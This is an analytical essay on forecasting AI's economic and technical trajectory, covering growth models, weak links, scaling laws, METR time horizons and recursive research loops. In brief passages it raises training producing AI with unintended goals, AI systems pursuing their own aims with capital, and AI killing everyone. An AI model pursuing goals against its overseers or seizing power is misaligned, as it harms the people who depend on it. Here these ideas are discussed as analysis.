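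Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* to argue that even partial automation could produce explosive growth, which they define as 30 percent a year or more. They acknowledge that this depends on how long the rise takes. A hundredfold rise over ten years is growth of 58 percent a year, but over a century it is less than 5 percent. The assumption that machine work is free and unlimited is also an exaggeration. If machines added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold.

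### Acemoglu's small changes

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) gives a well-known low estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the productivity gain equals the affected tasks' share of the economy's output multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks.

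He took his inputs from other researchers' studies. About 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of roughly 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's result is small because he assumes that AI will make a limited set of existing tasks somewhat cheaper. He had evidence for how many tasks would be affected and how much cheaper they would become, but it came from early language models and from judgements about what they could do. In a reply, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices, used different evidence and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure (cited in Jones and Tonetti 2026, *Past Automation and Future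 A.I.*).

Acemoglu's formula is reliable only for small changes. In the ten-task economy, machines eliminate the cost of nine tenths of production. Multiplying that share by the 100 percent saving gives a gain of 90 percent, but output in the model rises at least tenfold. The formula therefore can't show that AI's effects will be small, because it is reliable only if they are.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the related objection that Acemoglu presents his paper as an evaluation of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ways AI could cause them, including its effect on scientific research. This is a fair criticism of the paper's scope. Empiricrafting also disagrees with the model, but praises Acemoglu for stating his assumptions clearly enough for others to challenge and for making a numerical prediction that people can later check.

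### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for much larger changes. They use the task-based model to measure past automation, then run it forward with AI as the latest stage. They set σ at 0.3, which makes weak links very restrictive.

Two simple calculations show how limited the gains from AI could be. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and doing all of that work infinitely well would raise output by less than 1 percent. If half of all paid labour, used as a stand-in for cognitive work, were done infinitely well, output would rise by less than 20 percent.

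Both calculations assume that displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks. If half the workforce lost its cognitive jobs and took up the remaining human work, with average productivity and no extra equipment, the same formula would give a gain of almost 50 percent. This is still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, so weak links matter a great deal at this elasticity. But the smaller figure understates what the economy could produce after people changed jobs.

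The evidence for 0.3 is indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite one review of such studies that arrives at 0.3, and two recent papers that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these figures, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above one, that share should have risen. Together, these findings are good evidence that σ is below one, but 0.3 is near the low end of what the estimates allow.

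Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines did in each past decade. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them. The tool estimated that the automated share of tasks in US private business was 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. From this they calculated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth.

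Jones and Tonetti call this use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and they tested how much their results depend on it. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The historical finding therefore relies heavily on one unusual source. The results have also changed between drafts. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) quoted an abstract that gave the minimum gap across industries as 5 points, and the draft of 29 March gave it as 3. Also in February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised automation's share of past growth as "around half".

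#### Two futures

Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model. Automation raises output, part of which funds research. Research improves machines, which leads to more automation. They calibrate this loop twice, each time setting its parameters to match a different set of past data.

In the first calibration, machines everywhere improve as they have in private business as a whole. Growth starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend.

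In the second calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 6 percent by 2030 and nearly 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This calibration starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the actual rate.

A later version of Jones's model seems to produce faster growth, reaching 13 percent by 2040 in its top scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's July critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The critic expects at least 30 percent by then, mostly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also asks whether the model's parameters would stay the same once AI changed how research works.

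The long-run outcome depends on how many of the hardest tasks machines eventually do. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities: machines never do 3 percent of these tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. In the business calibration, all three give nearly the same growth for 75 years. After that, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year in the first case and explodes in the last. Jones and Tonetti present all three because the historical data support them equally well. That is the right response to an underconstrained model, although readers who see only the headline figure of 2.5 percent may not notice that there are three cases.

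#### Close to the threshold

Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the research loop in one number, Φ. If Φ is below one, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above one, growth keeps accelerating. Their approximate formula is

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%.

Here x is the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve at their own tasks, a value Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. The 3 percent is the economy's initial growth rate. Φ is about 1 for business, where the automation rate is 1.7 percent, and about 2 for the computer industry, where the rate is about 4 percent.

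Their more exact value of Φ for business is 0.95. If population grows by 1 percent a year, the eventual growth rate is 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year. The model approaches that rate so slowly that growth looks almost normal for generations. Small changes in Φ greatly change the eventual rate, which is 9 percent at a Φ of 0.90 and 49 percent at 0.98. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the approximate formula gives a Φ of 1.3, and growth eventually explodes even at the automation rate of ordinary business.

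The model's slow start is better supported than its long-run outcome. Even with Φ at 2, growth takes about 40 years to explode. But both calibrations use past automation rates, so the prediction of a slow start assumes that AI spreads no faster than computers took over the computer industry's own work.

### Machines that can replace all labour

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, ask what happens if AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth without more workers. In their simplest example, output is

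Y = A × K + B × L.

K is capital, L is labour, B is how much a worker produces, and A is how many new machines one machine can build in a year. Even if A never rises, machines can keep multiplying, and growth is rapid unless A is very low or people save almost nothing. If research raises A, the growth rate keeps rising.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption, which present data don't support. Trammell and Korinek themselves say that the elasticity between capital and labour is currently no greater than one, citing the same review of estimates that Jones and Tonetti use to justify their σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat the low elasticity as a constraint that loosens only as machines take over more tasks, while Trammell and Korinek treat it as a condition that sufficiently advanced AI would end. They therefore disagree about how much of today's economy will persist, and more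 precise estimates of today's elasticity would not settle that.

Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect full automation eventually, though not by any particular date. If people can build machines that do all human work, at any fixed cost, then rising wages will at some point make those machines cheaper than people. This holds only if such machines are possible and wages keep rising until then.

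Economists also consider natural resources, which machines can't multiply. Suppose resources earn a fixed 5 percent of income, roughly the upper limit of their share today. If the amount of land is fixed, the steady growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today these include labour, so the share is about 67 percent, and technological progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 1.5 percent. After full automation only the 5 percent remains, and the same progress produces growth of 20 percent. Economists can defend a fixed share because the resource share is small and isn't clearly rising, but this evidence comes from an economy in which labour was usually the scarcer input. If machines turned out to be poor substitutes for resources, the resource share would rise as machines became plentiful, and growth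 would slow down.

#### Research that pays for itself

Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for AI to restart the historical feedback loop between output and ideas. They assume that AI can substitute for people throughout the economy, so that investment can increase every important input. Output then grows ever faster if

λ/φ + β > 1.

The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research, adjusted for new ideas getting harder to find, and β measures how much output responds to more machines and AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/φ from a study of US productivity, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. For the two values to sum to more than one, β has to be above 0.68. If someone could copy every factory, office and worker, output should double, which would make β equal to one. β would still be above 0.68 if the copy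 raised output by more than about 60 percent.

Economists have measured the returns to research, and semi-endogenous growth theory explains several broad features of economic history. However, the models' results depend mostly on the assumption that AI can substitute for people everywhere, and the measurements come from an economy where it could not. A single scarce input could also keep β below 0.68.

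In a second calculation, which leaves out technological progress, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if people save 20 percent of their income and the hardware to replace one worker costs less than about $15,000. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that cost from the price of computer chips and the amount of computation a human brain seems to perform, and got $15,000, exactly at the threshold. Estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously, and one ten times higher would have ruled out explosive growth at 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out the cost of robot bodies, but they expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years.

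They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned against high confidence, partly because the prediction applies economic models to conditions in which no one has validated them. They also thought many objections to explosive growth were too vague to show how much growth a bottleneck would allow.

### How many research tasks have to be automated?

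Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, examine whether automating part of research would be enough for explosive growth. They model several research sectors that help each other. For example, better chips help people write better algorithms, which in turn help people design chips. Automation offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas and makes these spillovers larger. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a calibration in which automating 13 percent of the tasks in every sector makes growth explosive. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished much more slowly than returns elsewhere.

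The 13 percent condition looks incompatible with *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), where growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The condition depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of tasks automated. It has no separate term for how easily one task can substitute for another, the parameter that holds growth back in Jones's work. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues also find that explosive growth is possible with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The 13 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to an economy where weak links strongly limit growth, because the speed of automation matters more there than any fixed share.

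Two papers from autumn 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates making AI systems more capable from reducing the computing power needed to run them. Efficiency gains have an effect like population growth, because a laboratory can run more automated researchers on the same chips. Without these gains, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and progress can't keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour, data, and computing power for experiments as inputs that could weaken the self-improvement loop as it speeds up.

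The AI company OpenAI has published some direct evidence about weak links in this kind of work. In November, it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied greatly by type of work. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

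A rough calculation shows why the spread matters. Suppose that monitoring, launching and writing this code each took a third of researchers' time, and that every success saved all the time a person would have spent. People would still do 54 percent of the work, so the team would be 1.9 times as fast. Perfect monitoring would raise the speedup to only 2.1 times, while bringing the coding tasks up to 79 percent success would raise it to 2.8 times. The calculation assumes that researchers need all three kinds of work in fixed proportions, which is the strictest form of weak link. OpenAI's data show that some tasks are harder to automate than others, but not whether researchers can get by with less of the hard ones.

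OpenAI predicted in September, in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It named computing power as another limit. So a company trying to automate research expects the pattern that Jones and Tonetti describe.

The speed of the change fits Jones and Tonetti's model less well. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents failed to complete fell from 77 to 54 percent. Taken at face value, agents learned to do about 30 percent of the remaining tasks in seven months, compared with about 4 percent a year in the computer calibration. The two measures aren't equivalent, because one AI company is a tiny part of the economy and OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI also warned that changes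 in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Jones and Tonetti describe their two calibrations as extremes, but even with these caveats, the figures are a reason to doubt that the computer industry's past is an upper limit.

Judgement may remain a weak link for longer. In August 2026, researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing, and six days to answer them. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them based on poor data, and they responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

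OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account of where ideas come from, though their account was already changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers working on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

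## How do AI researchers choose what to extrapolate?

AI researchers extrapolate mainly by extending measured trends, modeling AI research as a feedback loop, or reasoning from general theories about goals and intelligence. Those who extend trends point out that the trends have held through many changes of technique. Those who model feedback loops reply that a trend can break once AI takes over the research behind it. Theorists argue that a general enough theory applies even to minds unlike any measured so far.

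### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code. So GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent.

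A neural scaling law describes how loss falls as developers use more computation:

L = E + a / C^b.

Here L is loss, C is the computation used in training, and a and b are positive numbers that researchers fit to data. E is a floor on the loss, which exists because text is never fully predictable. For example, no model could reliably predict what a programmer will name a new variable.

Suppose the floor is 0.5, b is 0.05, and a model starts with a loss of 0.99. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11 percent of the gap between the loss and the floor, so loss falls to 0.937, then 0.889, then 0.847. Each improvement is smaller than the last, although it takes ten times as much computation.

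Researchers trust scaling laws because the same mathematical form has held while computation grew many thousandfold. Developers can also test a law within months by fitting it to small models and then training a large one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Conditions are favorable for this kind of extrapolation because only the scale changes, not the training method.

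Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and leaves its pretraining loss as it was. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with a score that combines many tests of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models:

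| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference in scores to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score.

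Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He still expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not say what they will be, so his forecast would be hard to prove wrong. It also rests on a few past cases, whereas developers have repeatedly tested the law behind the forecast of falling loss.

### Time horizons

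METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measure capability more directly. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

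GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of about that length.

METR extends the trend in time horizons with an exponential curve, which fit the data for systems released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. This instability shows that nobody can estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence against a ceiling.

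Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Over two years, one hour grows to about 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four months.

The measured doubling time of AI time horizons has fallen partly because METR changed its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. With the older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, with a margin of error from 129 to 211. Starting from a one-hour horizon, switching to the new tasks raises a two-year forecast from 21 hours to 48. The title of an early 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, implies a doubling time of 3.6 months.

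Forecasts made by extending the trend have sometimes been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of exceeding 40 hours. By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

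Forecasters also disagree about whether the faster growth will last. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning to match that on pretraining. If so, growth will return to its old rate once spending on reinforcement learning has caught up, leaving time horizons less than a year ahead of the old trend.

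One of Epoch AI's measures, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration seen in other measures, and it makes it risky to apply the faster trend to work that companies cannot easily train AI to do.

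#### Are the tasks like real work?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, because work that is slow for a person may be easy for a machine, and vice versa. METR's own research found that time horizons vary enormously between fields, which partly supports him. It also found similar exponential growth in those fields, which suggests that the growth rate carries over to other work better than the horizon's length in hours does.

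In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR for basing its completion times on a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also notes that the tasks involve no other agents, few scarce resources and little penalty for mistakes. If METR's testers were slow by the same factor on every task, all the time horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right. If the errors are larger on long tasks, the doubling time is wrong too. Long tasks are a particular concern because METR more often has to guess how long people would need for them.

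Automatic scoring can also make AI look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems are still improving exponentially on some work but are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

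In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI's horizons are much shorter on that work, and that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

The success rates that OpenAI published for its researchers' tasks allow a rough check. Fitting METR's kind of curve to them gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80 percent horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks covered by the data. Still, the same data can support a forecast of either fast or slow growth, depending on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

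### AI research as a feedback loop

A trend measured while people did the research may not hold once AI does it, so some researchers model the research process itself. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers a case in which AI does all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further gain takes more research.

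Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. In a simple version of the model, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling of efficiency take 11 percent less time than the last, so the eleventh takes less than a third as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and the eleventh takes almost six times as long as the first.

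Erdil and Besiroglu assumed returns to research across the whole economy that correspond to an r of 0.32, which would make progress slow down. A software-only explosion therefore requires much better returns in AI research than in research generally.

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better designs reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies.

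The table shows what r would be if research effort doubled every year, an assumption made only for illustration.

| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, designs only | 1.24 times | 0.3 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 0.7 |
| Patel and Han, designs and data | 1.9 times | 0.9 |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 times | 3.3 |

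These figures don't show whether r is above one. The low estimates come from small models, and some improvements help large models much more. The high estimate may include gains that depended on adding chips.

Davidson uses invented numbers to explain the problem. A company trains a model in 2025 using 10^25 calculations, and another in 2026 using three times as many. With the 2025 methods, matching the newer model would have taken 10^26 calculations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company applied its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the gain might be only 2.5-fold. The smaller number is the relevant one when the supply of chips is fixed. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check.

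There is more evidence about how much AI already speeds up research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

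Researchers couldn't infer r from even a reliable estimate of the speed-up. If r were 0.5, AI could still double the pace of research, but progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. To predict whether progress will slow, researchers also need to know how quickly the returns to research diminish.

METR has tried to measure returns directly in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six AI systems up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, and no system was cheaper than people for projects above about $3,300. The systems' returns therefore fell quickly in this contest, but people had already improved the program 78 times before METR's test, and stronger systems have appeared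 since.

### General theory and evolution

Some theorists think that trends and current research data are weak evidence about an AI far more capable than people. They start instead from claims about optimization, the search for whatever best achieves a goal. Their main example is evolution. Natural selection favored genes that led to more offspring, yet it produced people who use contraception. By analogy, training an AI to score well could produce an AI whose goal is something other than a high score. Theorists also defend this conclusion by counting the goals that would fit the same training, but evolution provides an actual example of the mismatch.

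A single case shows that something is possible, but not how often it happens. It is also unclear what training should be compared with, and the conclusion depends heavily on that choice, as it does with Hanson's and Yudkowsky's lists of precedents. Selection acts on genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, while training adjusts the connections in a network directly. Someone who compares training with a child's upbringing may reach a less worrying conclusion, because children often adopt the values they are taught.

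In 2021 Richard Ngo challenged Yudkowsky's use of such theories. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake about self-improving AI, in the debate with Hanson, and about consequentialism, the tendency to choose actions for their results. Both times, Ngo argued, Yudkowsky had relied on one powerful abstraction and neglected how messy abstractions become in the real world, so he expected a sudden jump from weak to strong versions of an ability, with little time for people to learn and prepare. Ngo's evidence was deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had produced capable AI without the self-improvement loop that Yudkowsky had emphasized.

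Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed AI would need self-improvement to reach human-level generality. He also thought the possibility of another surprise was no reason to doubt consequentialism unless one knew something specific about the surprise, especially since consequentialism is a much simpler idea. Ngo answered that people can expect surprises to undermine existing abstractions without knowing what the surprises will be.

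They also disagreed about evidence. Ngo wanted predictions made in advance, because people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know. Yudkowsky said that a deep theory rarely makes new predictions, because people have usually already noticed the patterns it explains. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans. He argued that anyone who declines to reason from them will still use some other theory to make predictions, without admitting it.

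Yudkowsky is right that refusing to theorize doesn't remove the need for assumptions. But any theory built on only two examples warrants low confidence, and he doesn't supply the independent check Ngo asked for in his replies. When Ngo asked how well governments might cooperate after a century's worth of change within a decade, Yudkowsky dismissed the scenario and said he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. Companies now sell driverless rides, so he was wrong. The error counts against his sense of timing more than against his theory of goals, which didn't imply a date.

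### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

Pachocki's essay included the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown if computation kept growing at a steady rate, because each tenfold increase in computation lowers loss by less than the one before.

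At the old rate, reducing the loss from o3's 0.902 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years. OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76 by November 2026, roughly 19 months after it released o3.

Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, so the old rate of 0.022 a year is an average of a sharp drop and a plateau. Forecasters who looked only at the plateau made a different mistake. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) described pretraining as apparently no longer improving with scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* later presented the case that this was a pause, in which companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve performance.

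The pause helps explain the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. The break in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the result of two years of research. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. This account is fairly credible because Pachocki's essay warns about AI speeding up its own development, and a larger role for automation would have strengthened the warning.

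Part of the contrast could come from the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI used little test data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens were harder to predict, the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the old rate look too slow, but it can't explain a break that came two years later.

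These explanations lead to different forecasts. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. If OpenAI was catching up, the rate may return to roughly that. If AI's contributions to research are growing, loss could keep falling quickly for longer. Even then, the new line can't continue indefinitely. It would reach zero in less than five years, and a model can't have zero loss on code that is partly unpredictable.

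Scaling laws can still hold despite the break, because they relate loss to computation for a given training method, while Cotra and Denain plotted loss against time. The trend over time can change if companies change their methods or how much computation they use. Yudkowsky had found the same ambiguity in Moore's law. A forecaster who extends a curve over time also assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing as before, and a good fit to past dates is weak evidence for that.

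Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break matching the faster fall in loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In 2025, someone using OpenAI's flat loss curve to predict slow progress in AI would have missed the gains from reinforcement learning. Concluding now that AI is improving seven times as fast would rely on the same weak link between loss and capability.

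## Do economists and AI researchers apply their training selectively?

Some writers on each side have relied on a principle where it helped their conclusion and dropped it where it didn't. As groups, though, economists and AI specialists hold closer views than their public arguments suggest. In a 2026 survey, the typical member of each group expected even very capable AI to bring fast but not explosive economic growth. The survey can't show whether anyone chose a model because they liked its conclusion.

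### The charge against economists

Steven Byrnes argued in August 2025 that economics courses teach habits that work well for most subjects but badly for AGI. One such habit is classifying AGI as capital, as if it were an injection-moulding machine. His other complaints are about equilibrium, GDP and trade.

A market is in equilibrium at the price where people want to buy as much as others want to sell. Byrnes uses two lessons economists teach to argue that AGI would have no such price. The first is that there is no fixed amount of work to do, so a larger workforce finds new things to do and wages need not fall. The second is that goods tend to get cheaper as firms make more of them. An AGI worker would be both a worker and a product, so both lessons would apply. Each new one would be as useful as the last but cheaper to make, so firms would keep making more. As a precedent, Byrnes cites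 the human population, which grew from a few thousand to 8 billion.

One critic correctly answered that a market can balance at every moment while supply and demand both keep growing, and that economists routinely model this. Byrnes is describing very fast growth, and Hanson's 1998 model already had investors buying machine workers in large numbers. The critic also expected shortages of chips and electricity. Byrnes replied that people would design around any scarce part, since brains show that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a human-level computer. He agreed that the loop could not run to infinity.

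He objects to GDP because it can grow slowly while daily life changes radically, if a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive. This is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of how much AI matters, but it also counts against people who predict an AI revolution and expect to see it in GDP.

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, is more concerned with assumptions that economists never write down. He says that an economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and that the hard part is deciding what to leave out. He thinks economists often start with an intuition and then choose assumptions and equations that lead to it, so they would have chosen different equations if they had started with a different intuition.

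Two of Kulveit's examples are preferences and property. Economists usually take what people want as given, but a five-year-old's parents can change what she wants by explaining, persuading, or choosing what she sees. Kulveit thinks adults could end up in the child's position relative to much more capable AI. A house belongs to someone because they are recorded as its owner and a state is willing to enforce their claim. A model that assumes secure property therefore also assumes something about who will hold power.

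Someone who asked Kulveit which conclusions change without these assumptions pointed out that forecasts of explosive growth seem to survive. An economy in which AI systems own capital and spend it on their own aims might grow just as fast, though who benefits would change a great deal. Kulveit's objection is therefore strong against forecasts of human welfare but fairly weak against forecasts of total output. He also calculates that an analysis resting on ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right, holds in only 0.6 percent of possible worlds. This is correct if the assumptions are independent and any single mistake overturns the result, which he would have to show for each model.

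Byrnes also complains that many economists reason backwards. He says they start from the premise that economies never behave in a certain way, then conclude that AI that would cause that behavior can't exist. He doesn't object to an economist saying that AGI would have enormous effects but is unlikely to arrive soon.

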